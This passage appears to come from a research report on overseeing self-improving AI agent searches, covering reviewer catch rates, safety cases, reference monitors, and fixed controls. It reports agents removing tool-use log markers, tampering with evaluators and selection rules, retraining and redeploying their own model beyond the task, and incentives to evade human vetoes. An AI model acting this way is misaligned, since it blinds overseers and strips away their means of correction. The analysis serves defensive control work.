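A simple model shows how missed faults accumulate. Suppose each step in a lineage has a 5% chance of introducing a fault, and the reviewer catches and removes 75% of faults. Each step then leaves a missed fault with a probability of 1.25%. If the steps are independent, the chance that a lineage of 40 steps contains no missed fault is

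$$(1 - 0.05 \times 0.25)^{40} \approx 0.60.$$

The next table gives the chance for other catch rates and lengths.

| Share of faults caught | 10 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 13% | 1% |
| 37% | 73% | 28% | 4% |
| 75% | 88% | 60% | 28% |
| 90% | 95% | 82% | 61% |

For a 40-step lineage to have a 95% chance of containing no missed faults, the reviewer would have to catch about 97% of faults. A second reviewer who independently caught 75% of faults would raise the chance from 60% to 88%, but one who missed the same faults as the first would not change it.

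The 5%, the 75% and the 30 minutes are assumptions, chosen to show how the parts fit together. The 37% in the table comes from an experiment by Dai and colleagues on a different task, and is the share of subtly altered records that the human panel flagged. Ordinary mistakes in code might be easier to find than those alterations, but faults an agent deliberately hid might not be.

A laboratory can measure its own catch rate by adding variants with known faults to the review queue and barring the controller from using them as parents. The estimate will be rough at first. If the reviewer finds 15 of 20 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 51% to 91%. The planted faults have to resemble real ones, or the reviewer will learn to recognise them.

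Planted faults may also help with reviewer fatigue. When 19 of every 20 changes are harmless, a reviewer can easily start approving changes out of habit. If the catch rate fell from 75% in the first 20 steps of a 40-step lineage to 50% in the last 20, the chance of missing no faults would be 47%, compared with 60% if the rate had stayed at 75%. Comparing the results for planted faults early and late in a shift would show whether the catch rate was falling.

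There is some evidence that even limited supervision helps. Roesner and Kohno cite experiments by Shi and colleagues in which a small amount of simulated human supervision substantially reduced the loss of safety as agents evolved. Real supervisors get tired, so they could help less than simulated ones.

### Reviewing everything or reviewing by risk

The argument for reviewing only some variants is that reviewers have limited time. A person with 20 hours can spend half an hour on each of 40 variants or two hours on each of ten. The longer review allows time to run the code, test unusual inputs and trace how the change affects other files.

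Suppose a quick review of all 40 variants catches 75% of the faults, while a thorough review of ten catches 90% of the faults in those ten. Whether the thorough review catches more faults overall depends on how the laboratory chooses the ten.

| How the time is used | Faults in the reviewed group | Faults caught overall |
|---|---|---|
| Quick review of everything | 100% | 75% |
| Thorough review of the riskiest quarter, good ranking | 80% | 72% |
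| Thorough review of the riskiest quarter, poor ranking | 40% | 36% |
| Thorough review of a random quarter | 25% | 22.5% |

If the ranking is good, reviewing only the highest-ranked variants works almost as well as reviewing all of them, and it may be better at finding subtle faults. Variants deserve a high rank if their changes affect logging, scoring, network access or how other programs are started, if their scores jump suddenly, or if they already have many descendants.

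The ranking is also the weak point, because a change can be more dangerous than it looks. SICA's unsafe habit came from an instruction, even though a small edit to an instruction looks less dangerous than new network code. Also, if changes that look risky wait longer for approval, variants whose changes look safe will reproduce fastest, whether or not those changes are safe.

The best argument for reviewing every variant is that variants inherit faults. An undetected fault in an early variant can spread to most of the archive. With the random sampling in the table, a lineage of 40 steps would be free of undetected faults only about 21% of the time, compared with 13% without any review.

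Random checks are still useful for testing the ranking. If reviewers keep finding faults in changes ranked as low-risk, the ranking is wrong. But a short run of checks provides little evidence. If reviewers check ten low-risk changes and find no faults, the fault rate among such changes could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

For a search the size of the DGM's, reviewing every parent seems better, since it takes only about 20 hours. The reviewer could add a thorough comparison of the whole lineage every five generations, so that a fault missed in the quick review would spread for at most five generations before someone had a second chance to find it. In a search with thousands of variants, review by risk is probably unavoidable, and the laboratory should limit how many descendants a variant can have before it gets a thorough review.

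### Approving a whole run

Reviewing variants is of little use if the search should not have started, for example because its sandbox is weak. Approval of a run is usually based on a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. Safety cases come from industries where failures can kill people.

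OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, extends the idea of a safety case from deployment to training. The company argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as a goal and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because more capable models behave in new and complex ways.

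*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes OpenAI's safety guidelines for training runs. The documents making the case for a run cover the model's training, its containment and the monitoring of its behaviour. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds in time to a priority alert. OpenAI must also be ready to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case.

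These proposals concern training that changes a model's weights, so applying them to searches that edit code is an extrapolation, but most of the procedure would carry over. The safety case for a search could specify the model, the sandbox, the evaluator, the files that agents may edit and the maximum number of generations. Approval would lapse when any of these changed. For example, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a stronger model halfway through a DGM run would require a new decision and a new test of the sandbox.

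In August 2026, Help Net Security reported that OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. A laboratory could similarly run ten generations of a search, read all the resulting code, and only then approve the next 70. The short trial would expose common faults but could easily miss any that appear only in later generations.

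The reviewers in OpenAI's scheme work for the company whose run they are judging, and they all read the same case, so several vetoes protect less than the same number of independent judgements would. The dissenting report is meant to counter this, and internal overseers such as the company's Safety and Security Committee can also see the documents. thezvi is unsure whether the proposals would be enough, but considers them far ahead of current practice if OpenAI carries them out in full. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and stronger evidence requirements, and that these were slowing its releases.

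## Keeping the controls out of the agents' reach

Every control in a self-improvement search depends on some part that the agents cannot change. For example, a reproduction gate fails if the controller doesn't enforce it, and a hidden evaluation fails if the agents can read its files. In an appendix to the Hyperagents paper, Zhang and colleagues point out that every working system has a fixed boundary, even if it contains only the hardware, the execution environment and the objective. A laboratory must therefore decide where to draw the boundary, and it may lose a control each time it lets the agents edit another part.

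### What each further permission puts at risk

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's language model from its scaffold (here called the harness). Some edits to the harness are much more dangerous to the controls than others.

Self-improvement searches usually start with prompts and tools. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *MOSS* that other self-evolving agents change only text, and they present their system's rewriting of source code as an advance, but the DGM and SICA already did this in 2025. An agent that can rewrite its source code can delete any safety instruction in its own prompt, and in SICA it can also rewrite the overseer, but controls outside the harness keep working.

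Once agents can edit their own logging, no control should rely on a variant's account of what it did. The DGM variant that removed its tool-use markers needed only that ability. Agents can also use it well. In one Hyperagents run, an agent added a check for paper reviewers that give nearly every paper the same verdict. One version of the reviewer had accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time, and its accuracy rose to 63% after a correction. However, a descendant with the same access can delete such a check.

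The improvement procedure determines which changes the agents attempt. Agents that can rewrite it, as Hyperagents can, may drop instructions that limited those changes. They can also change how much searching happens within one iteration. Zhang and colleagues observe that an agent that tracks its remaining budget could run a whole evolutionary search within a single round of self-modification. The controller would receive only the resulting variant. If the agent had tested twenty candidates on the usual tasks, the log would still show one attempt, and a reader could not properly account for the chance that the variant scored well by luck.

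If agents can edit how parents are selected, a safety score or a reviewer's refusal may no longer affect the selection. Letting them edit the evaluator makes every control that uses a score unreliable.

Model weights and infrastructure come last. Designers have a reason to let agents change the weights, because doing so can raise scores. *SIA-W* describes a framework that first improves the harness and then retrains the model on feedback from its tasks. On LawBench, a legal benchmark, the combination scored 16 percentage points higher than changes to the harness alone. In the DGM paper, Zhang and colleagues also anticipate agents that rewrite their own training scripts. All the other controls depend on the infrastructure, which includes the container settings, the proxy, the access keys and the machine that runs the controller.

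| Control | Loses its footing once agents can edit | What must stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer of a running agent | Prompts and tools, if the overseer is part of the harness | The overseer's code, prompt and power to cancel |
| Hidden evaluation | Logging, if the scorer reads the variant's log; otherwise the evaluator | Scoring code, answers and the source of the evidence |
| Tamper-evident log | Logging, if the harness writes the entries; otherwise infrastructure | The outside recorder, the signing key and the checkpoints |
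| Audit of inherited code | Model weights, because no patch shows what changed | The auditor, the reference copy of the code and the weights |
| Safety score in selection | Parent selection or the evaluator | The safety tests and the formula that uses them |
| Reproduction gate | Parent selection | The list of approvals and the program that enforces it |
| Sandbox | Infrastructure | Container settings, proxy, keys and host |

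Hidden evaluations and logs can fail as soon as agents can edit the harness, because both often take their evidence from it. Collecting that evidence outside the harness keeps them working until agents can edit the evaluator or the infrastructure.

### Anderson's reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) describes what such a fixed part needs. Anderson wrote it for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer safely. Its central idea is the reference monitor, a component that allows or denies every attempt by a person or program to use a file or other resource.

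A reference monitor must check every access, be impossible to tamper with, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. A program that can bypass the monitor avoids its checks, and a program that can alter it can grant itself permission. If the monitor is too large to check completely, it may have either weakness without anyone knowing.

In a self-improvement search, the variants are the programs that request access to resources such as the archive, the hidden tests, the log, the access keys and the model's weight files. The controller is the natural place for the monitor, since it already starts the evaluations and updates the archive.

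The controller has to be the only program that can start a container, release a test item or write to the archive, so that the search can't do any of these without it. The Polyglot solutions leaked because they were already inside the container, where no program checked who opened them.

A search that an agent runs inside one iteration is harder to prevent because it looks much like ordinary debugging from outside. The controller can limit the time and the number of model calls in each iteration, and allow only the final patch to leave the container. An unusual number of calls would also appear in the proxy's log.

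Protection against tampering requires a separate machine on which the variants have no account. It also requires someone to check a fingerprint of the controller's code before each run. The documented Hyperagents setup does not meet this standard because the containers can write to the folder that holds the scoring files, even if no agent ever exploits that access.

The third requirement is the hardest to meet. The controller needs fairly little code to do its essential work of comparing fingerprints, looking up approvals, applying the selection formula, starting and stopping containers, and adding entries to the log. But it relies on an operating system and container software that run to millions of lines, too many for anyone to verify completely. A laboratory can reduce the problem by running the controller on a machine with little else on it.

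A language model that audits patches cannot meet this requirement, because nobody can test it completely and it may judge the same patch differently on two occasions. It should therefore only advise the monitor. The model writes an opinion, a person decides, and the controller enforces a simple rule, such as refusing any parent whose code does not match an approved fingerprint.

The same division helps with the limits on automatic gates. No program can approve every real improvement and nothing else, but a program can reliably check whether a file has changed or an approval exists. The monitor should be limited to checks of this second kind.

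Even a perfect monitor enforces only the policy it is given. The DGM agents' prompt told them to leave the tool-use markers alone, but no access rule enforced that instruction.

### A fixed part that can halt the rest

A reference monitor allows or denies single requests. In the DGM paper, Zhang and colleagues suggest a fixed part that could evaluate and halt the rest of the system. They discuss using Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles, to build safety principles into self-improving agents from the start. They think it would be difficult to give the agents a reason to keep those principles while rewriting themselves. They suggest the fixed part, "an unmodifiable part of the system", only in a parenthesis, and do not develop or test the idea.

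The proposal moves the principles from the agents' prompts to a fixed part of the system, where they survive any number of generations. In a prompt, they survive only if no edit removes them, and selection will favour their removal if they lower the score. The agents may still stop following the principles after the move, but the fixed part can then detect this and act.

The fixed part needs its own tests to evaluate the rest, and evidence that did not pass through the agents' code. It also has to reach every place where a variant is running to halt the rest. Cutting off the proxy is a good first step, because a harness without a model can only follow the code it already has. The fixed part can then lock the archive and pause the containers, which preserves the evidence better than deleting them. Someone also has to cancel any access keys that the variants could have copied.

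The fixed part may crash. A laboratory can prepare for this, for example, by making the search depend on a permit that the fixed part renews every ten minutes. The controller stops if the renewals stop.

False alarms are a more awkward problem. Suppose the fixed part tests 80 variants and has a 1% chance of wrongly raising the alarm for each one. The chance of at least one false alarm during the run is 1 − 0.99<sup>80</sup>, or about 55%. Operators who often had to restart a search for no reason would be tempted to loosen the test. It seems better to halt the whole search only for clear violations, such as a change to a protected file or a connection to a forbidden address. If a test result is doubtful, that variant can be quarantined while the others continue.

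"Unmodifiable" should mean that the agents can't modify the tests. Researchers will still need to repair faults they find in them. They can do so between runs, with a log entry and a second person's approval, and then rescore the existing variants with the repaired version.

### When agents chose the parents

Hyperagents includes one experiment in which Zhang and colleagues also let the agents rewrite the rule for selecting parents, while keeping the evaluator fixed. The search began with purely random selection. In each iteration, the agent most recently added to the archive used its own version of the rule to pick the next parent.

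The researchers compared this with random selection throughout and with their own handcrafted rule, running each version five times. The scores below are averages over the test tasks in paper review and robotics. The starting agent scored 0.030.

| Rule for selecting parents | Test score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random throughout | 0.428 | 0.407 to 0.432 |
| Rewritten by the agents | 0.491 | 0.387 to 0.512 |
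| Handcrafted and fixed | 0.532 | 0.384 to 0.586 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rank the rules reliably. With five pairs of runs, the exact form of the test that Zhang and colleagues used can reach the usual 5% level only if all five pairs differ in the same direction. The results do suggest that the choice of rule was not decisive, since random selection achieved about four-fifths of the handcrafted rule's improvement.

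In every run, the agents soon replaced random selection with a version of a standard method called the upper confidence bound. It adds a bonus to each agent's score, and the bonus is larger for agents with few children. If s<sub>i</sub> is an agent's score on a common scale, n<sub>i</sub> its number of children, N the total number of children and c the weight on exploration, the agent's priority is

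$$s_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N+1)}{n_i+1}}$$

Suppose N is 20 and c is 0.2. An agent with a score of 0.8 and eight children has a priority of about 0.92, while a childless agent with a score of 0.5 has about 0.85. Several runs used a rule that multiplies c by 1.4 when scores stop varying much. The priorities then become 0.96 and 0.99, so the childless agent moves ahead and the search tries something new.

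These rules are sensible, but they performed worse than the handcrafted rule. According to Zhang and colleagues, this was probably because the rules had become complicated and sensitive to their settings.

The design still has a weakness that the trial did not test. The newest agent picks the next parent, and that parent's child becomes the newest agent. If a careless edit makes the selection rule sort the archive by date instead of score and take the latest entry, the newest agent will pick itself. Its child will inherit the rule and do the same, shutting out every other lineage until a later edit fixes the rule. This can happen even if the agents gain nothing from it. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive from Hyperagents and always built on the latest version, the median test scores were only 0.0 on paper review and 0.116 on robotics.

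One published example of an evolved rule includes a recency bonus, which favours the newest agents, including the one that supplies the rule. The bonus may just be a reasonable way to build on recent progress, and nothing in the paper suggests another purpose. A controller can limit the damage from either kind of rule by choosing some of the parents itself. If it drew every fifth parent at random from the approved variants, no lineage could monopolise the search.

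### Do fixed parts hold back progress?

Zhang and colleagues accept that a fixed outer loop improves stability and safety, but they list it as a limitation of Hyperagents. They would like agents to eventually modify the exploration loop and the evaluation protocols, then the execution environment, and finally the hardware. Their searches stopped improving within a few hundred iterations, and they suspect that the fixed tasks and evaluation signal were the cause.

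The evidence so far favours keeping the selection rule and the evaluator fixed. All the main results of Hyperagents, including the gains that carried over to mathematics grading, came from searches that kept both fixed. In the one trial that relaxed selection, the fixed rule scored highest. No experiment in the paper lets agents edit the evaluator, so there is no measured benefit to weigh against the risk.

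The argument from stagnation is stronger for long searches, where an agent may learn all it can from the same 60 tasks. This is a reason to change the tasks, but researchers can do that themselves by supplying harder ones between runs and testing the best earlier variants on them. Researchers can also let agents propose a selection rule, try it in a separate search, and hold it fixed for the next run if it works.

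Zhang and colleagues kept the final test tasks away from the agents, but acknowledge in their safety discussion that agents could still game the training scores. They also expect the safety of such systems to depend increasingly on how faithful and robust the evaluation signals are. That expectation is hard to reconcile with a plan to let agents rewrite the evaluation, unless some other fixed test checks the rewritten one.

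In their discussion, Zhang and colleagues also warn that self-modifying systems could evolve much faster than people can audit them. They doubt that absolute guarantees or full interpretability are the right frame for this problem. They prefer to weigh the benefits of delegating decisions against how much people are willing to trust the system, which depends on how transparent it is and how well people can control it.

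A fixed controller gives researchers direct control over the pace of the search. In Hyperagents, the agents cannot change the number of iterations. If reviewers fall behind, a laboratory can make the controller wait for them. The laboratory could not rely on this pause if the agents could edit the outer loop.

### When an agent gains by changing its reward

Whether agents will try to alter these parts depends partly on how they make decisions. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses this with causal diagrams. An agent can have an incentive to alter anything that its decisions can influence and that influences the reward it is trying to maximise. A reward function that the agent can edit meets both conditions.

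Take an agent that can either work on its tasks or spend the same time editing its evaluator.

| Action | Tasks really solved | Reward from the later evaluator | Reward according to the present evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Edit the evaluator | 0 | 10 | 0 |

An agent that maximises whatever reward it will later receive edits the evaluator. Everitt and colleagues show that designing the agent to judge possible futures by its present reward function removes the incentive to corrupt that function. The agent then prefers to work on its tasks, because its present reward function assigns no value to a future in which none are solved.

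However, the design can give the agent an incentive to protect its current reward function, even from researchers who want to correct a mistake, if the agent foresees that a new function would change its later behaviour. An agent that plans as if its reward function will never change has no incentive to corrupt or protect it.

Neither version stops an agent from feeding false information to a reward function it hasn't altered. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, and the removed markers in the DGM are an example of it. One of their remedies is to reward the agent according to its beliefs about the world, so it gains nothing by falsifying its observations. This would be difficult with a language model because researchers cannot reliably read its beliefs.

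*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), a single-author preprint, applies similar reasoning to human overrides. If an agent expects to achieve a goal worth 10, but there is a 20% chance that someone will stop it before it achieves anything, the expected value falls to 8. The agent therefore gains by making a veto less likely, whatever its goal is. In a search, it could do this without altering the gate, for instance by writing patches that reviewers find hard to follow.

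The argument assumes that the agent treats its goal as settled and sees no benefit in being corrected. An agent that is unsure of its goal, or expects reviewers to catch its mistakes, may prefer to leave the veto in place. Clark acknowledges that researchers dispute how many real systems fit the assumption.

### Selection needs no incentive

These designs address an agent's reasons for acting, but selection also spreads accidental edits that inflate scores. Suppose the agents can edit the evaluator, and each variant has a 1 in 200 chance of accidentally changing it in a way that inflates scores. In a search with 80 variants, the chance of at least one such edit is 1 − 0.995<sup>80</sup>, or about 33%. With 1,000 variants, it is more than 99%. An agent design that removed every motive for tampering would make score-inflating edits rarer but would not eliminate the accidental ones.

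The two routes can also merge. The first meta agent in Hyperagents is not instructed to raise a score, but by iteration 66 of one run, the agents had written an explicit target of 62% to 64% accuracy on paper review in their stored notes. The target was legitimate, and the agents could not reach the evaluator. But an agent that plans around its score is closer to the kind that Everitt and colleagues analyse than one that makes blind changes.

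The controller can apply their remedy to a search. Their safer agent judges the future by its present reward function. Similarly, the controller can score every variant with the evaluator that the researchers approved at the start, never with a copy from the variant's own lineage. Edits to the inherited copy then give a variant no advantage in selection, whatever caused the edits.

### An agent that replaced its own model

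All of this assumes that researchers know which parts are fixed. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the security company Irregular in September 2026, describes a test in which a supposedly fixed part changed. A coding agent was given the routine task of fixing an application that gave wrong answers. The same open-weight model powered both the application and the agent. Without being told to train or replace anything, the agent retrained the model and deployed the new version, which also replaced the model behind future instances of the agent.

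Irregular had given the agent access to the weights, the training tools and the means to deploy a new model, so the agent did not have to break out of a sandbox. Each kind of access could be legitimate for maintenance work, but together they made the weights editable. Agents were less likely to choose retraining when there was a clear fix in the application itself, and they did not reliably complete the whole update.

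In further experiments, Irregular showed that such retraining could remove a learned refusal. The new model could also absorb sensitive information and repeat it later without access to the source. By extrapolation, a variant that saw the hidden answers once could train them into the weights, and its descendants would inherit them even though no patch or file contained them.

When a search runs an open-weight model on the laboratory's own hardware, the weights are files on a disk, and they stay fixed only if no container can write to them. The provider of a hosted model already keeps its weights out of reach. A local model should run on a separate machine, and the controller should compare the weights' fingerprint with the approved one before each generation.

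Removing training tools may not stop a model from changing its own weights. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), written by the outlet's automated newsroom, describes a preprint by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them by writing code, with training tools switched off. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Smaller models made no edit or broke themselves, and the newspaper found no independent replication. The researchers want a person to confirm every new version a model makes of itself.

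In Irregular's test, a change to the shared model affected every service and agent that used it. To save resources, a laboratory might likewise use one local model to run the variants, audit their patches and watch for misbehaviour. A variant that replaced that model would also replace its own auditor and overseer. The models used for the controls therefore need their own copies of the weights, on a machine that the search cannot write to.
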